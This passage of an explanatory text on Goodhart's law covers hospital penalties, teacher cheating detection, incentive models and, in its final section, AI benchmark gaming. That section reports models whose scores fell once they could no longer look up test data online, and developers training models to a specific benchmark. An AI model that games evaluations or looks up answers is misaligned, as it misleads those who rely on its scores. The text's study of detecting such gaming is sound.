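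The disagreement therefore depends largely on what would have happened without the programme. If 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4 per cent of patients die after discharge in the three years before a policy, and 8.6 and 8.8 per cent in the two years after it, the average has risen but the trend hasn't changed. Small differences in how researchers estimate the earlier trend can decide whether they find extra deaths.

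Khera and colleagues also found that fewer patients were dying in hospital. Some of the patients who died after discharge may therefore be ones who would once have died on the ward, much as Nightingale's patients moved to a second hospital and died there. If deaths in hospital fall from 50 to 40 and deaths after discharge rise from 80 to 90, the total is still 130. Counting deaths from the day of admission avoids this problem.

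As of 2026, the dispute is unsettled. The claims that the penalties greatly reduced readmissions and that they clearly caused deaths both look too strong. A small rise in deaths is hard to rule out, and it would matter a great deal because the programme covers millions of admissions and may not have reduced readmissions at all.

### How to find a teacher who changes answers

Cheating can leave traces in the answers, because a teacher who hurriedly alters a pile of answer sheets seldom produces the mistakes that children would make. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for such traces in Chicago, using the answers that every pupil in grades three to eight gave to each question of the Iowa test between 1993 and 2000.

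They first looked for gains that vanished. Pupils whose teacher has changed their answers don't know any more than before, so they should do badly the next year, when somebody else teaches them. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest), did the same for those pupils' gain a year later, and calculated:

swing = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

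A class ranked at 0.98 this year and 0.05 the next scores 0.96 + 0.90 = 1.86. A class with an excellent teacher might also rank at 0.98, but its pupils keep most of what they learned. If they make an ordinary gain the next year, which ranks at 0.50, the class scores 0.96 + 0.25 = 1.21.

Then they looked for odd answers, using four measures:

- The least likely block of identical answers that several pupils gave to consecutive questions. Fifteen weak pupils who all get the last five questions right look suspicious, because those are usually the hardest. Ten bright pupils who all get the first five right don't.
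- How closely the pupils' answers resemble each other over the whole test.
- Whether the resemblance is much stronger on some questions than on others, as it would be if a teacher had altered only those.
- Whether pupils miss easy questions and get hard ones right, compared with pupils elsewhere who have the same total.

Honest classes sometimes have a big swing in scores or odd answers by chance, but they should rarely have both. Among most of Chicago's classes, the chance of a big swing rose only slightly as answers got odder, but it rose steeply among the classes with the very oddest answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the nearly flat trend from most classes to predict how many honest classes would have both signs, and counted the excess as cheating. If the trend predicts big swings in six of the 100 oddest classes and 30 have them, about 24 classes probably cheated, though the method doesn't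 show which ones.

Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year. Different thresholds gave figures from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent. They call this a minimum because their method misses so much. When they altered real answer sheets, changing six answers for half the class, the method caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught 4 per cent. But it rarely flagged honest classes. When they simulated a good teacher who raised half the class's scores by six questions, it flagged the class only 2 per cent of the time.

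In suspect classes, the questions that students answered most alike were no more likely to test a single skill than the equivalent questions in other classes. This makes it less likely that their similar answers and large gains came from a teacher spending months on one topic, such as fractions.

In 2002 the city let them check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. The table shows the gains in reading since the previous spring, in test points. The last row combines reading and mathematics.

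| Classes | Gain on the official test | Gain on the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and odd answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Odd answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheats were well ahead of the teachers with ordinary answers on the official test but well behind them on the retest, so cheating had reversed the order of the two groups. The same happened in mathematics, where the suspected cheats fell from 30.0 to 19.3 and the others only from 28.8 to 25.5.

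The average citywide gain in reading was 14.3, so the classes in the second row had looked slightly better than average, though their pupils had really learned about half as much as usual. The groups were small, with between 17 and 39 classes in each for reading. But a drop of 16.2 points is far too large to be explained by pupils caring less about a second test, since the randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3.

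Most of the increase in cheating under high stakes was in classes with weak pupils. In a typical year, about 1.1 per cent of classes met Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition of cheating on any one test. In classes well below average, the two reforms that began in 1996 raised that figure by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points. Above-average classes showed no significant increase. Allowing third-grade teachers to give the test to their own pupils was also associated with a rise of 0.67 points. Having somebody else give the test and collect the papers is an inexpensive remedy.

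In many classes, almost every pupil's paper ended with a long run of the same letter, as if a teacher had filled in the blanks. Jacob and Levitt left this practice out because a teacher could defend it as test strategy. Wrong answers lost no marks, so filling in eight blanks with four choices each would add about two correct answers. This may explain some of Chicago's large improvements at the end of the test, which would otherwise suggest that more children kept working.

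### Atlanta

Answer sheets, which Jacob and Levitt did not have, can hold more direct evidence of cheating. Pupils who change their minds sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, while a cheating teacher only corrects mistakes. In 1996 the company that marked the tests at Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut, found up to five times as many erasures as at other schools in the district. Of these, 89 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one, and scores fell significantly when the pupils sat the test again. The retest matters because a class told to check its work will also have more erasures than usual.

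Georgia analysed erasures on its state tests, and the findings in Atlanta led to a criminal investigation. In 2015 a jury convicted eleven of the city's educators over a conspiracy to alter pupils' scores. The former superintendent, Beverly Hall, died before the verdict. In *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains*, Aldeman notes that educators had received bonuses and national praise for the test results.

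He also points out that Atlanta's scores rose on the NAEP, which carried no rewards. Under Hall, the city tied for the biggest gain in eighth-grade reading among the places he compared, ahead of New York, Georgia as a whole and the average large city. In eighth-grade mathematics, it improved more than any of the others.

Altering state answer sheets could not have raised Atlanta's NAEP scores, so this audit test is good evidence that the city's eighth-graders knew more than their predecessors. Aldeman is right that the convictions don't prove that nothing improved. But the comparison doesn't show why scores rose. Better teaching could have raised them, and so could an influx of better-off families. Data on who was in eighth grade each year would help to show whether there was such an influx.

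The rise on the NAEP doesn't show that the state scores are accurate either. Suppose a city has 20 schools of equal size. Fifteen really improve, by 0.20 SD on both tests. The other five don't improve at all, but their staff change enough answers on the state test to report a gain of 0.60 SD.

| | Real gain, as on the NAEP | Reported gain on the state test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 honest schools | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD |
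| 5 cheating schools | 0 | 0.60 SD |
| Whole city | 0.15 SD | 0.30 SD |

The city has improved, but only half as much as it claims, and the five schools at the top of its table are the only ones that haven't improved. The NAEP can't be used to detect this because it doesn't report results for individual schools. A parent in Atlanta would have needed each school's erasure counts and, better still, a supervised retest like Chicago's.

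The city's average also doesn't show what happened to the children whose answers were changed. A pupil who can't read but has a passing score on file may not get extra lessons, and other pupils' gains don't make up for that. To measure the harm from the cheating, researchers would have to follow those pupils into later grades and compare them with pupils who had been equally weak but whose answers had not been changed.

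## Work out when a higher score means less of the real thing

In Chicago's retest, the classes with suspicious answers scored below the honest classes they had beaten on the official test. The city learned this from a second test, which most people reading a ranking don't have. But they often know how staff can raise the score, who is under pressure to do so, and roughly how much the schools or hospitals differ. That may be enough to judge whether such a reversal is likely.

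### Skill and distortion

Suppose that two things decide a school's score. One is how well it teaches, which we can call its skill, k. The other is distortion, d, the effort it spends on the score alone, for instance by drilling old papers. Each unit of distortion raises the score by b and lowers the original property by c, because the time for it comes out of ordinary teaching. The score S and the original property V are then

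S = k + b·d

V = k − c·d

In this example, b is 2 and c is 1. The last two columns show what happens if all three schools choose a distortion of 2.

| School | Skill | Distortion | Score | Original property | Score if all distort equally | Original property if all distort equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Fir | 9 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Oak | 8 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 6 |

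When the schools distort by different amounts, Oak comes top and its pupils learn least. When they all distort equally, every score is inflated and Elm's and Fir's pupils learn less than before, but the schools are ranked correctly. Differences in distortion therefore matter to a parent comparing schools, while the average amount matters to a minister who wants to know whether standards have risen.

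The general condition comes from the covariance of S and V, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Multiplying out the two formulas gives

Cov(S, V) = Var(k) + (b − c)·Cov(k, d) − b·c·Var(d)

Var is the variance, the square of the SD. If skill and distortion are independent, the middle term is zero, and S and V are negatively related when

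b·c·Var(d) > Var(k)

Distortion has to do harm, since otherwise c is zero and so is the left-hand side. It also has to vary more than skill, after allowing for how strongly it affects the score and the original property. With b = 2, c = 1 and an SD of 1 for skill, the correlation between S and V is 0.32 when distortion has an SD of 0.5. The correlation reaches zero when that SD is about 0.71, and falls to −0.32 at 1 and −0.76 at 2.

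Luck unrelated to skill or distortion adds nothing to the covariance. It makes a ranking less reliable but can't reverse it as a whole.

The middle term matters if weak schools distort most, which is plausible when they are the ones facing closure. Cov(k, d) is then negative, which makes a reversal easier if b is larger than c. Distortion can reverse the ranking even when it does no harm. If c were zero in the table above, the schools would score 10, 11 and 14 but deliver 10, 9 and 8. Cedar came top in the same way in the example that introduced rank reversal, where distortion didn't reduce anyone's learning either.

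Distortion needn't be disreputable either. Under Medicare's penalties, a hospital that tested more for complications lowered its score and probably helped its patients. That makes both b and c negative, so their product is still positive and the same condition applies.

### Putting rough numbers on it

1. List the ways in which staff could raise the score without improving the original property.
2. For the most important one, estimate how much it adds to the score and how much harm it does.
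3. Estimate how unevenly people use it, and whether the weakest use it most.
4. Compare the result with how much skill is likely to vary.

In the heart-surgery example, refusing the high-risk patients cut a hospital's published death rate by 1.8 percentage points but added 3 deaths per 100 patients. So b·c is 1.8 × 3 = 5.4.

If half of all hospitals refuse patients, d is 1 for half of them and 0 for the others, so its variance is 0.25. Then b·c·Var(d) is 1.35, and its square root is 1.16. If refusal is unrelated to skill, the ranking reverses unless the SD of hospitals' skill is more than about 1.2 deaths per 100 patients. That would be a wide spread for an operation that kills about 3 in 100. If only one hospital in 20 refuses patients, the threshold falls to about 0.5. If they all refuse, the variance is zero and the order holds, although more patients die in this case than in any other.

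### Why a reward for one task can harm another

The harm, c, depends largely on what people give up to raise the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how to pay someone who has several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was the American argument over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills tested.

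In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures with some error, and thinking skills, which nobody can measure. If the teacher doesn't mind the risk of an unlucky result, the best reward for each unit of basic skills is

value of a unit of basic skills − (value of a unit of thinking skills × displacement)

Displacement is how much effort the teacher takes away from thinking skills for each extra unit put into basic skills. Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 10 and a unit of thinking skills 15. If displacement is 0.5, the best reward is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, a quarter of what the basic skills are worth. If it is 0.8, the same calculation gives 10 − 12 = −2. A negative reward would mean paying teachers for low scores, which they could produce without effort, so the sensible reward is zero. If the teacher dislikes risk and the test is noisy, a positive reward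 should be smaller than this calculation gives.

Displacement can also be negative. If teaching children to read fluently makes it easier to teach them to think, a reward for reading brings more of both. With a displacement of −0.2, the best reward rises to 13, which is more than the basic skills alone are worth. Much of the argument about testing is a disagreement about the size of the displacement, which probably differs between subjects and ages.

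Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how careful or courteous he is, and the job is worthless if he takes no care. The builder is equally happy to put his effort into speed or care. Even the smallest bonus for speed would therefore lead him to put all his effort into speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price.

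This assumes the builder is willing to do some careful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the same of teachers. That seems reasonable for most of them, but where teachers are often absent or barely teach, pupils may learn little of either skill if teachers are paid a fixed salary.

The theory explains why rewarding a score can do harm, but not why a ranking would reverse. If all teachers have the same job and respond to the reward in the same way, they neglect thinking skills equally, and Var(d) is zero.

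It also suggests giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, as an alternative to lowering the stakes. Kentucky's elementary teachers could move time between mathematics and science because they taught both. A specialist science teacher has no mathematics lessons to expand, although the head teacher can still shift time between the subjects by changing the timetable.

### What higher stakes do to the differences

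People differ both in how good they are and in how easily they can raise their scores. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models each person as having a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can exceed it. As the stakes rise, people's scores reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

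A simple case from Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, shows why. Someone with natural action η and gaming ability γ produces a score of x. The reward is the stakes, s, multiplied by the observer's estimate of η, and the cost of gaming is (x − η)²/γ. If each extra point on the score raises the observer's estimate by β, the person does best by choosing

x − η = s·β·γ / 2

Doubling the stakes therefore doubles everyone's gaming. It also doubles the gap between good and bad gamers, which quadruples the variance of distortion while the variance of skill stays the same. In practice the increase would be smaller, because observers trust the score less as gaming spreads, which lowers β. In this model gaming does not harm η, so higher stakes only make the score less informative. Where gaming does harm, as in the skill-and-distortion model, higher stakes move a ranking closer to reversal.

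*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) finds that making a score harder to game can increase gaming. This happens when the score decides a price, such as a wage, and most of the differences between scores come from gaming. A partial clean-up then raises observers' trust in the score faster than it removes opportunities to game it, so the reward for gaming rises. Where rank decides who gets a fixed number of places, the paper finds that a clean-up always reduces the average amount of gaming. The results concern idealised markets and use no data from schools or hospitals, but they are a reason to keep running audit tests after a state has improved its examination.

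### Choosing from the very top

The covariance describes a whole ranking, but a prize committee or an ambitious parent looks only at the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied that case. They write a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of it, which may be luck or distortion. They then keep only the top fraction of scorers and ask whether M and G are still correlated among them.

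The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose that schools' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a school needs a score of 200 to win a prize. A school of quality 100 needs an error of 100 points in its favour, and a school of quality 0 needs 200. What matters is how far each kind of school overshoots the bar if it gets that lucky:

- With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same however much luck a school needed. Among the winners, a higher score is no sign of higher quality, and the correlation is zero.
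- With errors that follow a bell curve, schools that needed more luck overshoot by less. Good schools therefore still tend to score higher among the winners, and the correlation stays positive.
- With power-law errors, where enormous errors are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve, schools that needed more luck overshoot by more. If the overshoot averages half of the luck needed, winners of quality 100 score 250 on average and winners of quality 0 score 300. The correlation among the winners is negative.

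The exponential case is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of a weak Goodhart's law, in which choosing more strictly is useless but not harmful. By a rough calculation, if M and G have an overall correlation of 0.9, choosing more strictly stops helping at the top 14 per cent of scorers. Their average quality is 86 out of 100, and choosing only the top 1 per cent does not raise it.

For the bell-curve case, they assume that quality follows a bell curve too. The correlation between score and quality among top scorers then falls towards zero, but too slowly to matter much. With an overall correlation of 0.9, it is still about 0.65 in the top tenth and 0.54 in the top hundredth. Average quality also rises, from 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in the top tenth to 2.4 in the top hundredth.

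In the power-law case, choosing more strictly does harm, which they call the strong form of the law. With the overshoot used above, a school of quality 100 is eight times as likely to reach a bar of 200 as a school of quality 0, and the schools that reach it have an average quality of 67. If the bar rises to 2,000, the best schools are only about 17 per cent more likely to reach it than the worst, because every school needs an extremely large error to get there. The average quality of the schools that reach it falls to 51, hardly better than a random draw.

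The result also depends on how quality is distributed. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, so that a few candidates are far better than the rest, the correlation between score and quality approaches 1 at the very top, and the score becomes an excellent guide there.

### What the 49 per cent means

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case. They warn against selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. This limit equals the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. For ρ = 0.9 it is 0.484, which they give as about 49 per cent. So even with a correlation of 0.9, far higher than most school rankings could achieve, someone choosing among 100 schools should be satisfied with any of the top 49. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and choosing the top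 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures come from an approximation for very small errors, but at a correlation of 0.9 the error is about half as large as the differences in quality. They also assume power-law errors and a goal with a fixed upper limit. Under a bell curve, the top hundredth is still well worth choosing at a correlation of 0.9. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail too, though a thinner one than the error's, the harm in their example began only at about the top one in 4 million. The 49 per cent figure therefore applies to one kind of error and is not a general limit on how choosy a parent can be.

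### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error and goal are independent and changed the definitions. Under the new definitions, as selection becomes stricter, Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The power-law example above, where average quality drops back to about 50, is strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the new one.

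They found that when the goal and the error both follow bell curves, dependence between them makes no fundamental difference and the effect is benign. But they assume that the goal varies more than the error, which excludes the reversals described earlier. In the skill-and-distortion model, the error is S − V, or (b + c)·d. With b = 2, c = 1 and a variance of 1 for both skill and distortion, the error has a variance of 9 and the original property only 2. The highest scorers then have the least of the original property on average. Everything in this example follows a bell curve, so a reversal doesn't need heavy tails if the effort that raises the score also does enough harm.

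Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example is more alarming. The goal can't fall below zero, and the lower it is, the larger the error tends to be. As the bar rises, the average goal among those who clear it falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. In one setting, a tenfold rise in the bar cuts the average goal by a factor of about 100, and with a lighter tail by about 1,000, because then only a candidate with almost none of the goal is likely to have an enormous error. They constructed this case to show what is possible, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the results of both papers to AI systems.

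### Four sources of the error

The size and shape of the error matter less for choosing a remedy than where it comes from. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four sources, which often occur together:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses good luck. The winner is usually worse than its score suggests. This happens with every imperfect measure, but if the luck follows a bell curve and is equally variable for everyone, the winner is still the best bet.
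- Extremal: a link that held over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.
- Causal: the person using the measure intervenes and breaks the link. If two tests agree partly because some pupils are good at taking tests, and a teacher trains everyone in test technique, the two sets of scores will probably agree less afterwards.
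- Adversarial: someone with different aims responds to the measure. According to a story that may not be true, the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. In 1989, as Holmstrom and Milgrom mention, a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography pupils answers to the state's tests to improve her own rating.

How a case is classified depends on who is using the score. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher changing marks as a causal case if the teacher relies on those marks, and as an adversarial case if somebody else does.

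More data fixes only some of these problems. Averaging a school's results over five years removes much of the luck, but if the school drills pupils on old papers every year, the average is just as distorted as a single year's result.

### Hospitals where nobody died

Surgery provides a good test of what happens at the very best scores. Dimick and Welch (2008), in *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, used national Medicare records for five dangerous operations. For each operation, they identified the hospitals where no patient had died between 1997 and 1999, and compared their death rates in 2000 with those of all other hospitals.

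| Operation | Death rate in 2000, hospitals with no earlier deaths | Death rate in 2000, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery bypass | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Repair of the abdominal aorta | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Removal of colon cancer | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Removal of part of a lung for cancer | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Removal of pancreatic cancer | 11.2% | 8.7% |

For the first four operations, the differences were not statistically significant, so a perfect record was of little use to patients. For pancreatic cancer, the hospitals with perfect records were significantly worse. With five comparisons, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone, so the pancreatic result needs some caution.

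A plausible explanation is that the hospitals with no deaths had fewer cases, as MDedge reports. Suppose a small hospital does five pancreatic operations in three years, each with a 12 per cent risk of death. It has a 53 per cent chance of recording no deaths. A large hospital that does 60, each with a 6 per cent risk, has a 2 per cent chance. The small hospital is far more likely to have a perfect record despite its higher death rate, even though neither hospital has refused a patient or altered a form.

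This breaks the assumption that luck is independent of quality. Small hospitals' results vary much more by chance. *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* calculates that, for one major pancreatic operation, a hospital with 20 cases counts as a statistical outlier only if its death rate exceeds the benchmark by 18.6 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for a hospital with 200 cases.

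Small hospitals can also be worse. *Hospital Surgical Volume and Regional Disparities in Congenital Heart Surgery Outcomes* covers South Korea from 2002 to 2021. In the riskiest group of operations, 23 per cent of patients died within 30 days at hospitals doing 20 or fewer congenital heart operations a year, compared with under 4 per cent at hospitals doing more than 40.

When the worst performers also have the most variable results, luck can put them at the top of a ranking, or just as easily at the bottom, even if nothing has distorted the scores. Readers can guard against this by checking the number of cases before the death rate, and by treating a perfect record from a handful of operations as almost no information.

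### Which assumptions hold

The evidence on harm is mixed. Texas schools threatened with the lowest rating improved their pupils' later lives, so the effort that raised their scores did good and c was negative. At schools trying for a higher rating, low-scoring pupils ended up worse off, so c was positive. A single value of c for the whole state would hide this difference.

Distortion seems to vary a great deal. In the district that went back to its old test, mathematics scores were far more inflated at some schools than at others. In Chicago, only a small minority of classes seem to have cheated seriously. Real differences can also be very small. Calculus professors at the Air Force Academy differed so little that modest differences in how closely they taught to the examination could have reversed their ranking.

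The assumption that skill and distortion are unrelated is doubtful. When stakes were high in Chicago, most of the extra cheating took place in classes with weak pupils. Weak pupils don't necessarily have weak teachers, but if cheating was also more common among weak teachers, a reversal would happen more easily than the simple condition suggests.

Errors in most of these scores can't follow a power law exactly, because a pupil can't get more than full marks and a death rate can't fall below zero. Schools or hospitals that reach the limit tie at the top of the table. But over a limited range, a few cheating schools among many honest ones can have much the same effect as power-law errors. If 95 schools have errors of a few points and five have added 20 points by cheating, those five may account for most of the largest gains.

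### What scores alone can't show

Elm, Fir and Oak scored 10, 11 and 14. If none of them had distorted anything, those scores would be their true quality and Oak would be the best school. With the distortion shown in the table, Oak is the worst. The scores are the same in both cases, so a parent could not work out which is true from any statistical analysis of them. Estimating b, c or the variance of distortion requires some outside measure of the original property.

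*A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) proposes estimating how closely a score follows the true goal before anyone rewards the score and again afterwards. A weaker link afterwards suggests distortion. The working paper, *A General Test of Gaming* (Courty and Marschke, 2004), describes this as a fall in the correlation and reports evidence of it in a public-sector organisation.

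Comparing correlations from before and after the rewards were introduced is better than relying on a single one from afterwards, because a low correlation may mean only that the score was always a poor measure. If a test's correlation with later results was 0.3 both before and after, the rewards probably didn't spoil the test. If it fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the rewards may well have spoiled it, though a change in the test or in the pupils could also be responsible.

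Few governments have the earlier figure, because they seldom check a score against another measure until people complain about it. A ministry that plans to attach money to an examination could give an audit test in the same schools a year or two before the first payments, when the test costs little and nobody yet has a reason to distort the scores.

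## Apply the same checks to scores of AI systems

AI developers publish their systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a standard method of marking. A benchmark of mathematics problems, for instance, is a proxy for skill in mathematics. Customers and investors use these scores to compare systems, so developers have good reason to raise them by whatever means work.

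In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) compared the problem of misleading scores in AI with the same problem in hospitals and schools. Their examples include the gap between official and patient-reported waits in English emergency departments, and American teachers who changed their pupils' answers. They think AI makes the problem worse, because training a model means repeatedly adjusting it to improve a measured score. Programmers have long known one form of the problem as overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

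Two of their cases concern AI in schools and medicine. At least 22 American states used software that marked essays mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well. In medicine, researchers searched patients' records for predictors of stroke, and found that a colonoscopy and a benign breast lump were among the best. The records counted a stroke only if the patient had seen a doctor and had the right tests. Hospitals that scan more patients report more blood clots for much the same reason.

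### Try questions that nobody has worked on

Benjamin Recht and colleagues ran an audit test of this kind in 2019. Researchers had for years compared image-recognition systems on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recht's team gathered new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing systems on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the systems stayed largely the same. The old ranking was therefore still a good guide to choosing a system, although the old scores overstated how accurate that system would be on new photographs.

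In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), agents built on a language model wrote a program to find the short patterns in DNA where particular proteins attach. On a set of 132 proteins, the program scored 0.842 and STREME, a standard program for the job, scored 0.803, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the agents had received feedback on 15 of those proteins while they worked. Without those 15, the scores were 0.837 and 0.797, so the lead was practically unchanged. Anyone who knows which cases a developer used can do the same calculation.

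Keeping questions unseen is harder when a system can search the internet. The blog post *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes work by Han and colleagues, who blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that held some of the test data. Some models' scores on question-answering benchmarks then fell by 15 per cent. Testers used to guard against leaks by writing questions after a model's training had ended, but that doesn't help if the model can look up the answers during the test.

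### Give every system the same preparation

Even when no model has seen the questions before, one may have had far more practice than another at questions of that type. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from training on the test's own questions, and they say it is "not a malpractice". It resembles how Texas teachers could use old papers to coach students in question formats.

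One remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. Suppose one developer trained its model on thousands of exam-style questions and another used none. The first model scores 70 and the second 55. After both train on the same thousand practice questions, the first scores 72 and the second 71. The lead falls from 15 points to 1, so most of it came from familiarity with the test.

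In the skill-and-distortion model, a ranking is correct when everyone distorts equally, and this remedy is meant to equalize the distortion. It works only if practice has diminishing returns. If practising on a thousand questions added 10 points to any model's score, regardless of earlier practice, the first model would keep its 15-point lead.

Practice seems to have diminishing returns on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. Newer models had appeared to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. After giving the models equal practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that old and new models followed the same trend. High accuracy had also seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size, but with equal practice, accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes.

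Benchmarks of similar skills often rank AI models differently, which leaves a buyer unsure which benchmark to trust. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models equal preparation before testing them on 24 benchmarks, and the rankings agreed much better. Even within one family of models, where the rankings had disagreed strongly, they now agreed almost perfectly. Multiplying one number for each model by one number for each benchmark reproduced nearly the whole table of scores.

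That regularity suggests an easy check for people who can't retrain models. A model that does far better on one famous benchmark than its other scores would predict was probably trained for it. But agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that any of them measures what a customer needs, since they may all share a flaw. Zhang and colleagues also accept that testing models as released remains useful for judging how they will perform when deployed. Most customers will use the model as sold, without training it further.

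The choice of practice material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained copies of one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Depending on the source, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems differed by more than 16 points. A tester could therefore change the ranking by choosing different practice questions. Official practice sets don't always solve this, since the one for MMLU consists largely of reading comprehension, although the benchmark tests general knowledge.

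Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. Training on that question teaches the model the form of the test. The model then answers each of the benchmark's questions many times without seeing the answer key, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. If nine of 16 attempts at a question give 12, the training reinforces 12, even if 12 is wrong.

Researchers compared a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions of it that various teams had trained further to reason better. In published results, those versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. When the researchers gave every model the same preparation, the lead almost disappeared. Versions called DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, still kept a consistent advantage.

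The models might simply have learned the benchmark's questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of the 500 problems and tested them on the other half. The two sets of scores were very close.

They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. That fits the method, since a model can hardly learn new mathematics from its own most common answers. But equal scores at the end don't quite prove that nothing but familiarity was missing at the start. A pupil who catches up after a month of practice may have needed that month to become reliable as well as to learn the format. The 27 points also came from several teams' own papers, so differences in how the teams ran the tests may account for some of those points.

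Unfamiliarity with a test can also make a score too low. Wang and Heckel used a benchmark in which a model diagnoses patients from their history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Models without special training did badly at first. After preparation, their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors, even without a separate set of medical training cases. A hospital that rejected such a model on its first score might have done so because the model was unfamiliar with the test's format.

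### Ask whether users are better off

Researchers can also compare a benchmark score with the judgement of the people the system is for. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, did this for HotpotQA, a benchmark in which a system reads parts of ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard scores compare the answer and the chosen sentences with ones that people marked as correct. They asked members of the public to rate the output of ten systems from the leaderboard. The scores correlated poorly with the ratings, and the more often researchers had used a score, the less informative it had become.

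Ratings can also mislead. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with two systems that helped people make decisions. People found one more helpful and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other. Ranking the systems by satisfaction would have put the less effective one first. Similarly, students at the Naval Academy gave lower ratings to instructors who made them work.

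Measuring what people achieve with a system is better than asking whether they like it. In software, researchers can let programmers use an AI tool for some tasks and not for others, then compare how long the work takes. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* recommends such experiments over further repairs to benchmarks, but adds that the experiments are still very rare.

### Look for missing questions and missing versions

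Every AI system answers the same benchmark questions, so no one can pass the hard ones to a rival, as a hospital can transfer a dying patient. But a different mix of questions can still change the ranking. In this invented example, two models take a benchmark of 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones.

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Score with 80 easy, 20 hard | Score with 50 easy, 50 hard |
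|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 30% | 82% | 62.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 45% | 81% | 67.5% |

A customer with mostly easy work should buy A, and one with a lot of hard work should buy B. The published scores, 82 for A and 81 for B, would mislead the second customer even if nobody had cheated.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, worked out how far the mix can distort a comparison. They place every question on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. Let W be the average distance one would have to move the questions to get the mix the customer wants, and L the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes along the scale. Then

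|gap on the benchmark − gap on the wanted mix| ≤ L × W

If W is 0.1 and L is 0.5, the mix can shift the gap by at most 0.05, or 5 points, so it can't by itself produce a larger lead. Customers seldom know L, but they can ask for results broken down by difficulty, which would immediately show the reversal in the table.

Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks. Ten had a W of at least 0.10 when compared with an even spread of difficulty. An even spread is only their default for when nobody knows what mix is wanted. A company that answers simple customer queries has no reason to want an even spread.

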